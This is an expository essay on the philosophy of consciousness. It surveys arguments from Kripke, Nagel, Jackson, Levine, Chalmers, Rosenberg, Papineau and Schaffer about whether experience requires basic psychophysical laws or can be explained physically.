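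Yet it certainly seems that pain could have occurred without C-fibre firing, or C-fibre firing without pain. Identity theorists have to explain this appearance away, and the case of heat suggests how. People identify heat by the sensation it gives them, so when they think they are imagining heat without molecular motion, they are really imagining something else producing that sensation. This explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. In Kripke's image of creation, God makes heat just by setting molecules in motion, and making it feel hot to someone is a further task. Making C-fibres fire and making the firing hurt also seem to be two tasks, but if pain were C-fibre firing, there would be only one.

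Kripke also attacked the idea that a brain state counts as pain because of its causal role. A brain state could have had different causes and effects, so on this view the very pain someone has now could have existed without being a mental state at all. Kripke found this absurd. Lewis could accept this counterintuitive conclusion because he thought "pain" names whatever fills the role, much as "the winner" names whoever comes first.

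Kripke concluded that physicalists had given no convincing reason to think that the physical facts metaphysically necessitate the facts about pain. He added that the failure of the usual analogies did not prove that there were no others. He did not propose a psychophysical law, but if pain and C-fibre firing are distinct, the correlation between them is real and needs an explanation.

### Bats, Fred and Mary

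Thomas Nagel had been more cautious in a 1974 essay, reprinted with a recent lecture as *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024). Humans can learn a great deal about how bats' brains use sonar to find their way, but what sonar is like for the bat seems accessible only to creatures similar enough to take up its point of view. Successful reductions in science leave particular points of view behind. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge without knowing how it looks, because its look is an effect on observers. An experience has no such separate appearance to set aside, so describing it more objectively seems to lead away from it.

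Nagel said that it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. He thought people were in the position of an ancient Greek who hears that matter is energy and has no idea how that could be true. His conclusion was therefore about explanation and understanding. In the 2023 lecture, he rejects dualism as well. He suspects that an experience and its brain state are necessarily connected aspects of a single state, for which nobody yet has a concept. A theory of that state would not need a contingent law to link the two aspects, but it would still have to mention consciousness, because the state would be mental as well as physical.

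Frank Jackson wanted an argument against physicalism that did not depend on the limits of human imagination, since physicalism does not imply that people can overcome those limits. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), he describes Fred, who always sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Scientists could learn everything physical about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like. Jackson also describes Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees red, she learns something. Jackson concludes that she did not know everything before, although she knew everything physical, and that physicalism is therefore false.

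This conclusion is about facts, but Jackson also had a view about laws. He was an epiphenomenalist about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He was less hopeful than Broad had been about understanding the laws that govern qualia. He argued that human beings may never understand them, because natural selection never favoured creatures who could.

Lewis and the philosopher Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains an ability, as someone who has read every book about cycling does on learning to ride. She can now recognise red at sight and imagine it at will. If that is all she gains, she was not missing a fact, and no law is needed to account for one. She does gain these abilities. But on seeing a tomato she might also think, "so this is what it has been like for other people all along". That thought would be false if their colour experiences differed from hers. An ability cannot be true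 or false, so she seems to have acquired a belief as well.

Jackson himself gave up the argument in the late 1990s. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he reasons that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes, and that nobody should hold an opinion that goes beyond what the best account of its causes requires. He concludes that what she learns cannot go beyond the physical. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds, as he had, that qualia have no physical effects, because the redness of Mary's experience would then play no part in changing her brain. But it does not show where the original argument goes wrong.

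In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson argues that people mistake the properties an experience represents for properties of the experience itself. In Sobrado's interview *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (2025), he gives the example of a pain that moves down someone's arm, though nobody thinks the pain literally travels. Likewise, he holds, the experience of seeing red has no special redness for Mary's books to have missed. When she leaves her room, she gains a new way of recognising how her own visual system represents things. Closer to Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument* reports Torin Alter's objection that this restates the puzzle, since one can still ask whether Mary could have worked out in her room what it is like to represent something as red in the way that sight does. Unless Jackson can show that she could, he has explained only why people might be mistaken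 about her.

### Levine's explanatory gap

Levine agreed with Kripke that pain differs from heat, but not that this refutes physicalism, because an identity can hold even when people can easily imagine it being false. He argued for the weaker conclusion that identifying pain with C-fibre firing leaves something unexplained. Molecular motion explains everything about heat apart from how it feels. C-fibre firing may similarly explain how injury leads to avoidance, but it does not explain why the firing feels like pain. As far as anyone can tell, the firing could have come with a different feeling. Levine called this an explanatory gap.

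The gap also makes it hard to know which identity is true. Pain might be only C-fibre firing, or it might be either C-fibre firing or the opening of hydraulic valves. Both hypotheses fit everything people could observe about human beings and aliens. If some feature of C-fibres explained the feeling, scientists could check whether the valves had that feature too. Levine thought that without such an explanation, the question may have an answer that nobody can find.

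Levine also considered whether the link between brain and feeling needs an explanation. As far as he knew, the gravitational constant G, which fixes the strength of gravity, does not follow from any deeper law, and people accept its value as a brute fact. He replied that brute facts belong at the bottom level of nature, while consciousness appears only in highly organised systems, where a materialist should expect everything to be intelligible in terms of lower levels.

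That is a good reason for a materialist to be troubled by the gap. But someone who is not committed to materialism could instead treat the link like G, as something a basic theory states without explaining. Levine did not do this in 1983. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his later work has moved toward strong emergentism and a primitive relation of subjective experience, which puts him closer to Broad than to Smart.

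## The argument of 1995 and 1996 that consciousness needs its own basic laws

In 1995 Chalmers outlined an argument, which Levine had left open, that the link between brain and experience belongs among the basic principles of nature. *The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers, 1996) sets it out at length. He argues that a physical account of anything describes its structure and dynamics, meaning how its parts are arranged and how they change. Nobody can derive the presence of experience from such facts, so experience must be a further feature of the world. But experience also varies systematically with the state of the brain. Since the laws of physics do not account for this regularity, other basic laws must do so.

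Broad had already said much of this. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers said that his 1995 article had contributed only a catchy name ("the hard problem"), a minor reformulation of familiar points and one way of dealing with them. But Chalmers hoped for a set of laws short enough to print on the front of a T-shirt, whereas Broad had wanted at least one law for every kind of sense-quality, a view that Smart had made look extravagant.

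### What a physical account can explain

Biologists explained the gene by finding what stores hereditary information and passes it on. Once they had shown how DNA does this, nobody could sensibly ask whether DNA was really a gene, because being a gene just is doing that job. Chalmers thinks nearly all explanation in the higher-level sciences works this way. He calls the causal role that something plays its function, and he later put the argument about consciousness in three lines:

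1. A physical account can explain structure and function, but nothing else.
2. Someone who has explained structure and function has not yet explained consciousness.
3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

The first premise rests on the claim that physical laws relate quantities such as position, mass and charge, so anything derived from them will only describe how things are arranged and how they change. If that is right, even a startling discovery about the brain would not explain consciousness. For example, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that consciousness depends on quantum events in microtubules, protein structures in the skeleton of a neuron. Chalmers replied that the same question arises for these events as for ordinary neural firing, namely why they should come with experience.

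Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. To derive from physics that something is alive, a biologist needs a rough idea of what being alive consists in, such as reproducing, adapting and metabolising, and physical facts must be able to satisfy it. The only serious candidates for a definition of experience are functional, such as that a state is conscious if its owner can report it or use it to control what she does. Chalmers thinks that such definitions change the subject, and compares them to making world peace easier to achieve by defining it as a ham sandwich.

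Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved that there is something to explain besides the performance of functions. In *Reply to Mulhauser's Review of The Conscious Mind*, he describes this as a premise about the problem rather than its solution. His informal surveys suggested that people accept it by two or three to one. Lewis would have been in the minority, since he defined pain by its causes and effects, and anyone who agrees with him can reject the premise and therefore the argument.

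### Zombies, and the step from conceivable to possible

The zombie argument reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Let P be the conjunction of all the physical truths about the universe, including the laws of physics, and let Q be some truth about experience, for instance that someone is in pain. In the form that Chalmers later gave it, with "physicalism" for his "materialism", the argument is:

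1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Premise 3 follows from what physicalists claim if it is limited to positive truths, such as the truth that someone is in pain. Chalmers adds this limit because P does not imply that there are no angels. A world could have all of our physics and also some angels made of ectoplasm, and nobody thinks that this refutes physicalism.

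In support of premise 1, he says that he can find no contradiction in the description of a zombie, just as he can find none in the description of a mile-high unicycle. Anyone who thinks the zombie description is contradictory should be able to say roughly where the contradiction lies. He also suggests reaching the idea of a zombie in steps. Many people can make sense of a silicon copy of a brain that has no experience, and it is hard to see how replacing the chips with neurons could make the description contradictory.

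Still, people can be wrong about what they can conceive. Someone might think he is conceiving that Fermat's last theorem is false when he is only imagining mathematicians announcing a counterexample. And nobody can survey the consequences of P as easily as they can picture the parts of a unicycle. Chalmers replies that more detail about neurons would matter only through the more sophisticated functions it makes possible, and that these functions do not imply experience either. The reply is fair, but it relies on the argument about structure and function, so zombies add less independent support than their fame suggests. Chalmers says in his reply to Mulhauser that his case does not rest mainly on them.

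Premise 2 infers possibility from conceivability, an inference that faces a well-known obstacle. It seems conceivable that water is not H₂O, yet if Kripke is right, this is not possible. Chalmers handles such cases with two-dimensional semantics, which gives a word two rules for what it picks out in a possible world. The primary intension treats that world as if it were the actual one, so "water" picks out whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes there. The secondary intension holds fixed what the word refers to in our world. Since the liquid in our lakes is H₂O, "water" then picks out H₂O in every world.

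If a world's lakes contained a different liquid, XYZ, then water in that world would not be H₂O under the primary intension, while under the secondary intension the lakes would contain no water. The world is possible under either intension, and Kripke's discovery affects only how to describe it. Appealing to that discovery therefore doesn't rule out the zombie world. Whether or not "consciousness" is the right word for what zombies lack, nothing in their world feels like anything, so it differs from ours. Chalmers thinks the two intensions of "consciousness" agree anyway, because whatever feels like an experience is one.

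A physicalist could instead apply the move to the physical words. Perhaps "mass" refers to some hidden nature that produces experience, and the imagined world matches ours only in the behaviour that physicists describe. Chalmers takes this seriously, but points out that the hidden nature would have to be experiential, or nearly so, and would be basic. The other reply is that some worlds are conceivable under the strictest standards but still impossible. Many physicalists do resist premise 2. Chalmers finds no other example of such an impossibility and thinks it would be a brute fact about what is possible, much stranger than a brute law of nature.

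He adds that accepting such impossibilities would make little difference to the shape of a theory. The principles that link brain states with experiences would still not follow from physics, so anyone explaining experience would have to take them as primitive, though as metaphysical necessities instead of laws. A physicalist can avoid this only by showing that brain states and experiences are the same thing, which would leave no link to state.

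### Deriving a glider and deriving an experience

The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg tried to show, without appealing to what people can conceive, why the derivation fails. Rosenberg's *The Argument against Physicalism* uses the Game of Life, an artificial universe that the mathematician John Conway invented. It is an endless grid of squares, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. Its whole physics is a rule for updating the squares. At each step, a square is on next if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and is otherwise off.

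A glider is a pattern of five squares that travels across the grid (# means on):

```
start     1 step    2 steps   3 steps   4 steps
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At the start, the top square touches only one other square that is on, so it turns off. The empty square below the middle of the row of three touches all three, so it turns on. After the rules have been applied to every square four times, the original shape is back, one place further right and one further down.

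This derivation is complete without an added law about gliders. It uses the rules, the starting arrangement and an understanding of what a glider is, which is a pattern with this shape that moves in this way. Grids with other rules can have gliders too, so "glider" is not a term of Life's physics, just as "temperature" is not a term of mechanics. Conway proved that Life patterns can carry out any computation and copy themselves, and Rosenberg allows that a Life universe might contain organisms, ecologies and even economies.

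Rosenberg denies that the rules could ever imply an experience. They specify only that "on" differs from "off" and how the two follow each other. He calls this a bare difference, and argues that patterns of bare difference can imply only more such patterns. To derive an experience the way one derives the glider's motion, someone would need a description of what having the experience consists in, and an arrangement of on and off squares would have to be able to satisfy it. Rosenberg thinks no such description exists, because experiences have content beyond their differences. For example, a fine mixture of red and yellow dots can look orange, but yellow and green dots in the same arrangement produce a different colour, even though he takes the two pairs of hues to be equally far apart.

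Rosenberg then argues that real physics is like Life in the relevant respect. Physicists introduce mass, charge and spin as distinct quantities and characterise them by the laws they obey. These laws are more complicated than Conway's, but the added complexity doesn't seem to supply what Life lacked.

Physicalists could object at several points. A functionalist would say that the missing description exists. If being in pain is having a certain organization, then a Life pattern with that organization is in pain, and this follows from the rules as strictly as the glider's motion does. Someone who thinks pain is a specific kind of nerve activity would say that Life has no pain because it has no nerves, and that this implies nothing about our world. The coloured dots are weak evidence against either view. They show that one relation of difference does not fix a colour, but orange has many relations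 to other colours, and seeing it affects what people do in many ways.

Another objection is that physical things, unlike squares in Life, have an intrinsic nature behind their behaviour, and that experience comes from this nature. Rosenberg is sympathetic, but he denies that this rescues physicalism, since physical theory wouldn't describe that nature. The Life example is most useful for showing what a derivation of experience would need. Whether anyone could supply it depends on whether experience has a content beyond structure, and Rosenberg, like Chalmers, relies on introspection to claim that it does.

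### Why the extra feature would need laws

Experience could be a further feature of the world without there being laws about it, since experiences might come and go at random. But experience is evidently connected with the brain in a regular way, and Chalmers argues that this regularity must have basic laws behind it. It either follows from more basic laws or is basic itself. If it does not follow from the laws of physics, then at least one basic law must lie outside physics.

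He expected experience to be only an output of such laws, as in E = f(P), but he allowed that the new basic property might be something simpler than experience that yields experience in combination. He called this a protophenomenal property. The basic laws would then mention that property, and facts about experience would follow from them.

Chalmers compares accepting experience as basic with what happened to electromagnetism. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electric and magnetic effects by existing mechanical principles. This failed, so they accepted charge and electromagnetic forces as basic, and Maxwell supplied new basic laws. (The real history is less tidy, since Coulomb had measured the force between charges in 1785 and Maxwell worked with mechanical models.) Nobody concluded that physics had become supernatural, and Chalmers sees no reason to conclude this if scientists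 accept experience as basic too.

The comparison shows that adding a basic property can be respectable science, but it gives much less support to the claim that experience is such a property. In Coulomb's law, the force between two charges is F = Cq₁q₂/r², where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between them and C is a constant. Charge is in the law because it makes a difference to F. Someone who doubted that charge was needed could watch two charged balls push each other apart. In E = f(P), experience is only the output and no motion depends on it, so no comparable observation could persuade a doubter.

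However, physicists would have given up charge if they had found a better explanation of the motion. Experience can't be replaced in this way, because nobody introduced it to explain something else. Chalmers made this point when the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked him for independent evidence for "postulating" experience. He replied that experience is one of the things a theory has to explain.

Chalmers gives a similar answer to critics who compare him with the vitalists. Dennett imagines a vitalist who insists that biologists have explained reproduction, growth and the rest but not life itself. According to Chalmers, there were hardly any such people. Real vitalists doubted that a merely physical system could organise itself, adapt and reproduce. They brought in the vital spirit to perform these functions, so they no longer needed it once biochemists had found the mechanisms. He thinks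 Patricia Churchland's comparison with heat and Paul Churchland's with light also fail, because the physical theories of heat and light leave out only how warmth feels and how things look.

This answers the charge that Chalmers's reasoning would have supported vitalism, but it does not show that experience is more than function, which Dennett denies. When Dennett examines his own experience, he finds only reactions and abilities that need explaining, and he says nothing is left if you subtract the functions. Chalmers replies with an analogy from Rosenberg. Subtracting the hue from a colour may leave nothing of the colour, but a colour also has saturation and brightness.

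### Awareness and the structure of experience

Chalmers also proposed three principles that a theory of consciousness might contain. In his reply to Mulhauser, he explains that he inferred them from regularities between what the brain does and what experience is like, especially in his own case, and did not deduce them from the mere fact that he is conscious. He also relied on other people's reports and on simplicity. He pointed out that without simplicity as a guide, the evidence would fit a law under which people are conscious only in odd-numbered years.

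Chalmers's principle of structural coherence is that consciousness and awareness always occur together and have the same structure. A person is aware of something, in his sense, when information about it is directly available for her to report and to use in controlling her behaviour. Experienced colours, for instance, vary in three dimensions (red to green, yellow to blue and black to white), and the visual system also represents colours in three dimensions. Likewise, a severe pain takes over more of a person's behaviour than a faint one.

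Part of this match is unsurprising, because anyone who can report the difference between two shades must have a brain that registers it. The more substantial claim is that awareness is always enough for experience. Chalmers considers the possibility that experience also needs some extra factor, X. His own case doesn't rule out that X is being Australian, but he rejects this as arbitrary, and he thinks it is also arbitrary to require that a conscious system consist of living cells. Many people would say that biology is a much better candidate than nationality, and Chalmers has a further argument against their view.

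### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

According to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, two systems have exactly the same kind of experience if they share a functional organization in enough detail to fix how they behave. A system's functional organization is the number of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. It does not matter whether the parts are neurons, silicon chips or the people of China with radios. Chalmers defends the principle by supposing that it is false and drawing out the consequences.

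Suppose, then, that a robot has the same organization as Chalmers, with chips for neurons, but has no experience at all. Surgeons could in principle turn Chalmers into the robot by small steps. They first replace one neuron with a chip that receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can signal to each other directly. They continue until no neurons are left. Each chip does what its neuron did, so behaviour never changes.

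Chalmers imagines being at a basketball game during the replacements, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. By the end of the series, he is assumed to have no experience. If his experience disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would wipe out a whole field of experience, and the laws of nature would contain a sudden jump unlike any known to physicists.

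The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers calls a system in the middle of the series Joe, who may see pale pink where there used to be bright red. Joe still has the original organization, so he says the uniforms are dazzling and judges that they look that way to him. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the robot was conscious.

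The philosopher John Searle had described a similar case in which the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the system for this horrified thought to occur. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely does not think that the chips are having the thought. Some blind patients with brain damage do insist that they can see, but unlike Joe's, their reasoning is impaired.

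This argument from "fading qualia" leaves open whether the robot's experiences are the same as the man's. It might see blue where he sees red. A gradual drift from red to blue would not make Joe wrong about how vivid his experiences are or how many shades he can distinguish. So Chalmers added an argument from "dancing qualia":

1. Divide the replacement into ten stages, each involving a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from red to blue, so at least one stage must make a difference that a person could notice if she had both experiences.
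2. Go back to just before that stage. Beside the neurons that are next in line, install a silicon circuit that does the same job, with a switch to decide which of the two is connected to the rest of the brain.
3. While the neurons are connected, the subject sees an apple as red. When the switch connects the chips, she sees it as, say, blue.
4. Flip the switch back and forth. The colour now changes repeatedly before her eyes. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way, so she doesn't flinch, remark on it or come to believe that anything has happened.

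Chalmers thinks it absurd that someone could look straight at such a change and not notice it. He admits that the argument has some small gaps. For example, it does not rule out slight shifts of shade or unattended changes at the edge of vision.

A more serious difficulty is that, as Chalmers says, performing the experiment would be pointless, because the subject would report a steady red whatever happened. Someone who thinks that experience depends on biology can reply that the set-up guarantees that she will notice nothing, so her failure to notice is just what the biological view predicts. The result is absurd only if experience and judgement correspond in every healthy mind. That is very plausible for human beings with ordinary brains, but it is close to the principle of structural coherence, and whether it also holds for half-silicon brains is part of what the argument was meant to settle.

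The two thought experiments are compatible with the possibility of zombies, who are also wrong about their experiences, because the experiments concern what the actual laws of nature allow. Chalmers says explicitly that they do not come close to showing that it is logically impossible for a system with the same organization to have different experiences, or none.

### Which principle could be basic

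If organizational invariance is true, it is a law of nature that a system organized like a human brain has experiences like a human being's. Chalmers did not think this could be a basic law. He said it would be odd if fundamental laws connected complex functional organizations with experiences, and he expected such connections to follow from something simpler. Smart similarly could not believe in ultimate laws about billions of neurons. Structural coherence is unsuitable as a basic law because a basic law should be exact, and "awareness" is a vague term when applied beyond human beings. It is hard to say, for example, whether a fly has it. The two principles also leave open how simple a system can be and still have experience, and why a given experience feels as it does.

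To find a basic law, Chalmers turned to information, roughly as the mathematician Claude Shannon defined it. Information in this sense is a selection from a range of possibilities and need not mean anything. A light switch can be in countless positions, but the lamp responds only to whether the switch is above or below a certain point, so in its effect on the lamp the switch has two states and carries one bit of information. A dimmer has a continuous range of states. Experiences also form structured ranges of possibilities, such as the three-dimensional space of colours, and Chalmers noticed that the same structure appears in the brain's processing of colour. He conjectured that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and an experiential aspect.

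A law about information would avoid Smart's objection, because the physical side of the law could be as simple as a difference between two states. It might also explain the other two principles. The same information can exist in neurons or in silicon, which fits organizational invariance. If brain processes and experiences realise the same information, their structures will match.

But the conjecture is still far from a law. Chalmers wanted basic laws that would let someone predict experiences perfectly from the physical facts. The double-aspect principle doesn't determine whether all information comes with experience. If it does, even a thermostat might have some experience. The principle also doesn't determine which quality goes with which state, since exchanging two qualities throughout could leave the structure of the space unchanged. And in his account, the information a thing carries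 depends on which of its effects one considers. The switch has two states if one considers its effect on the lamp, but many more if one considers the shadow it casts on the wall. A basic law would have to specify which effects count. Chalmers did not claim to have solved these problems, and he described the ideas in that chapter as the ones in his book "most likely to be entirely wrong".

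## Physicalist replies: identity, grounding and the denial of experience

If experiences are physical, there is no need for a law about information and experience, or any other psychophysical law. But physicalists still have to explain how facts about experience fit into the physical account of the world. Some of their answers include a principle that links brain states with experiences and cannot be derived from physics. Such a principle may be one of Chalmers's basic laws under another name.

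### One state, two concepts

Many physicalists now accept much of what Jackson and Chalmers say about knowledge. They agree that Mary learns something when she first sees red, and that nobody could deduce how pain feels from a complete description of the brain. But they deny that this makes pain something additional to the brain's physical state. In their view, people have two ways of thinking about a single brain state, and reasoning alone does not lead from one to the other.

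Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, compares pain with common salt. People think of salt as a white crystalline substance that has a distinctive taste and dissolves in water. Someone who knew all the physical facts about the world could perhaps work out that sodium chloride fits this description, and conclude that salt is sodium chloride. This would not work for pain, because people think of pain in terms of how it feels, not as whatever fits a certain description. The case for identifying pain with the firing of certain neurons therefore has to rest on evidence. The two occur together, and their being the same thing would explain why a trapped nerve causes pain and why aspirin relieves it.

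A "phenomenal concept" picks out an experience by how it feels. Mary acquires one when she sees red. Brian Loar, whose 1990 paper is the standard starting point for this approach, thought that such concepts work by recognition. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, explains the idea with a cactus. A walker may recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany, while a botanist thinks of the same kind in theoretical terms. The walker picks out the cactus by the visual experience it gives him, but according to Loar, someone who recognises a pain needs only the pain itself to pick it out. Papineau models phenomenal concepts on quotation. Just as a sentence about the word "cat" can contain that word in quotation marks, he thinks a thought about an experience can contain the experience.

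If phenomenal concepts are like this, it isn't surprising that physical knowledge never seems to account for the feeling. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet defend this approach in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. They say that however much physical information someone has, she can always think that all of it might be true and *this* feeling still be absent. People with such concepts could think this even in a purely physical world, so our being able to think it is no evidence that our world contains more than the physical.

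### Whether identities need explaining

Papineau thinks it is a mistake to ask why pain accompanies the firing of the neurons, because he holds that the pain is the firing. One can sensibly ask why Mark Twain had two names, but not why he was the same man as Samuel Clemens. Papineau suggests that people ask about pain anyway because they find the identity almost impossible to believe, as he does himself. Even physicalists say that brain processes "give rise to" experiences, which describes them as two things, like fire and smoke, rather than one, like sodium chloride and salt.

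This is a plausible account of why the question feels so pressing, but it leaves open whether the dualist intuition is correct. Some of Papineau's opponents think the intuition has a good source, because to think of pain by how it feels is to grasp its whole nature. If pain were physical, they argue, anyone who had felt it could tell. Papineau replies that having an experience is different from knowing everything about it. A faculty that always revealed every essential feature of its object would be unlike any other human faculty. He seems to be right, and dualists who rely on complete revelation expect too much of introspection.

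Another objection, from Chalmers, is that other scientific identities follow from more basic facts. Mary could deduce from a complete physical description which substance is water and which molecules are genes. Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that scientific explanation depends on such deductions. They imagine that historians who study Mark Twain compare notes with historians who study Samuel Clemens, and find that the same events occurred in both lives. The historians conclude that there was only one man because this is simple and removes an extraordinary coincidence, not because it follows from the meanings of the names. Block and Stalnaker think scientists have similar reasons for identifying water with H₂O, and could have them for identifying an experience with a brain state.

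The history of chemistry supports these physicalists up to a point. As Papineau says, nineteenth-century chemists identified salt with sodium chloride about a century before anyone understood atoms well enough to derive its whiteness or solubility. Chalmers (2013), in *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem*, allows that scientists might have reason to believe an identity before they can explain it, but he thinks an explanation must at least be possible if the identity is true.

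Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied to Block and Stalnaker that the familiar identities meet this condition. Suppose someone knew what every particle was doing, what everyone's experiences were like, and that this information left nothing out. She could work out which stuff fills the lakes and conclude that it is H₂O, without needing a definition of "water" in terms of particles. Similarly, in the historians' case, a complete record of the particles would show one man signing some papers "Clemens" and others "Twain". But physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts admit that no such record would show that the firing of a neuron hurts.

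### Two ways of being basic

Suppose pain is the firing of certain neurons, but nobody could derive this from physics. Chalmers pointed out in 1995 that the principle linking pain to this firing would still be a starting point for explaining experience, even if physicalism were true.

This is possible because a principle can be basic in two ways. It is explanatorily basic if nobody could derive it from anything else, however much they knew. It is ontologically basic if it describes a connection between distinct things and nothing deeper is responsible for that connection. In Newton's theory, the law of gravitation is basic in both ways. "Pain is the firing of these neurons" would be only explanatorily basic, because if it is true, pain and the firing are one thing, with no connection between distinct things to describe.

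Chalmers objects that identity theorists take a principle with "the epistemic status of a fundamental law" and declare it an identity. In other areas of science, he says, scientists support identities with explanations and treat principles they cannot derive as laws. Levine partly defends the identity theorists, arguing that the necessary connection between pain and the brain can be explained, because it follows from the identity together with the general truth that a thing is necessarily itself. Chalmers answers that this leaves the identity itself unexplained, and he agrees with Levine's 1983 claim that brute facts belong at the bottom level of nature.

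Identity theorists can say that they have a better motive than saving physicalism, which is to explain how pain makes people wince. If physical events have purely physical causes, as Lewis assumed in 1966, pain can cause wincing if it is a brain state. A law of the form E = f(P) does not give pain this causal role. Identity theorists can also argue that their view leaves fewer things in the world. These are serious considerations, though not purely experimental ones. Gertler argues in *Dualism* that physicalists and dualists both combine scientific evidence with armchair reflection, and that both go well beyond what the evidence establishes.

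Whether identity theory keeps consciousness out of the fundamental laws depends on what it means for one law to follow from others. If pain is the firing of certain neurons, then the facts about pain could not have differed unless the physical facts did, and a complete list of the connections between distinct things in nature would not mention pain. But no one could deduce the facts about pain from the physical facts alone, so a textbook from which readers could work out everything that happens would have to state the identity. Identity theorists therefore eliminate the psychophysical law, if the identity is true, but they still have to mention consciousness in their basic explanations. If they need a separate underivable identity for each kind of experience, they have about as many starting points as Broad had laws.

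### Chalmers's dilemma

Identity theorists also answer the charge that their identity is suspiciously unlike other identities. They say that nobody can derive it because phenomenal concepts are special. Chalmers (2006) argues that no such answer can succeed.

The special feature of phenomenal concepts, which we can call C, might be that they work by recognition, for instance, or that they contain the experiences they are about. Physicalists who appeal to C need it to explain why people find a gap between brain and experience. They also need to explain in physical terms why people have C, since otherwise C would be as puzzling as experience. Chalmers asks whether a zombie would have C. He assumes here only that zombies are conceivable, which these physicalists grant, not that they are possible.

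If one can conceive of a physical duplicate of a human being that lacks C, then physics doesn't explain C, for the same reason that it doesn't explain experience, and physicalists have replaced one explanatory gap with another. This happens if C is direct acquaintance with the nature of one's own experience, because nobody would predict such acquaintance from the structure of the brain alone.

If instead any physical duplicate must have C, then zombies have it too. Chalmers argues that C then cannot explain what people know about their experiences, because zombies lack that knowledge. He imagines Zombie Mary, who has also grown up in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees a red thing, she gains the ability to sort red things together, and she can think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she cannot learn what it is like, whereas the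 real Mary does. Since both of them have C, it cannot account for the difference.

The philosopher Katalin Balog suggests that a zombie who claims to be conscious is telling the truth, because "conscious", as the zombie uses it, refers to one of the zombie's brain states. She compares zombies with imaginary people she calls Yogis, who can recognise some of their own brain states directly even though those states have no feel. Chalmers replies that a Yogi who enters a new brain state learns almost nothing, only that this sort of state is this sort of state. He also imagines an argument between two zombies, in which one insists that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond any function and the other denies it. Chalmers and the physicalists he is addressing would side with the first speaker if the two were human, but it is plausible that the second would be right when both are zombies.

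Murillo-Lara objects that zombies are the wrong test because they lack a kind of mental state that humans have. If sharing our situation requires having all our psychological attributes, zombies could not share it, whatever their concepts were like. Physicalists can add that if experiences are brain states, an actual physical duplicate of Mary would see red and learn what she learns, just as she does. In their view, Zombie Mary is conceivable only because phenomenal concepts do not reveal that experiences are physical.

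All this is consistent, but it assumes the identity. Someone who already believes that pain is a brain state can use phenomenal concepts to explain why the belief is so hard to accept. Phenomenal concepts also show that, without a further argument from what people can conceive to what is possible, the gap in understanding does not refute physicalism. But they give someone who is undecided no reason to think that physicalism is true.

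### Grounding

Some physicalists prefer to say that a person is in pain in virtue of the state of her brain, rather than that pain is a brain state. This relation is called grounding. It differs from identity because it relates two facts, and from causation because the pain is not a later effect. In *The Ground Between the Gaps*, Schaffer (2017) uses grounding to argue that the explanatory gap is real but not unique to consciousness.

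Schaffer's main example is a water molecule. Philosophers disagree about when several things make up a further thing. Universalists think any collection of things does, however scattered, while nihilists think none ever does. A nihilist can agree with a chemist about where two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom are and how they interact, but deny that there is also a molecule. Neither view contains a contradiction. Schaffer concludes that nobody can deduce the molecule's existence from the facts about the atoms alone. One also needs a principle, such as that atoms arranged in this way compose something whose mass is the sum of theirs.

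Schaffer finds gaps of this kind wherever something less basic depends on something more basic. One can conceive of a "dead world" with all of our particles but no organisms, because the particles never compose anything. Few people would say this makes life nonphysical, and Schaffer thinks zombies are no greater threat to physicalism. He likewise says that Mary's ignorance isn't limited to colours, because if she knows only physics and neuroscience, then for all she knows there are no societies either.

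In Schaffer's account, a principle of grounding connects basic facts with less basic ones, much as a law of nature connects causes with effects. He gives a deliberately simple example in which pain depends on three C-fibres. Each can fire with an intensity from 0 to 5, and the principle is

M = P₁ + P₂ + P₃

where M is how much it hurts and each P is the intensity of one fibre. If the intensities are 1, 1 and 5, the pain is 7 out of a possible 15. Anyone who knew the principle could calculate this, provided that she also had the concept of pain.

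Such a principle looks just like a psychophysical law of the form E = f(P), an objection Schaffer anticipates. He accepts that his "root principles", the ones that do not rest on any others, mention experiences. But he denies that this makes experiences ultimate grounds, the basic facts on which everything else depends. He compares root principles to laws of nature, which are not extra causes, and to rules of inference, which are not extra premises. A root principle likewise only links the ultimate grounds with what they ground. On his view, the ultimate grounds are all physical, so God would have needed to create only the physical world.

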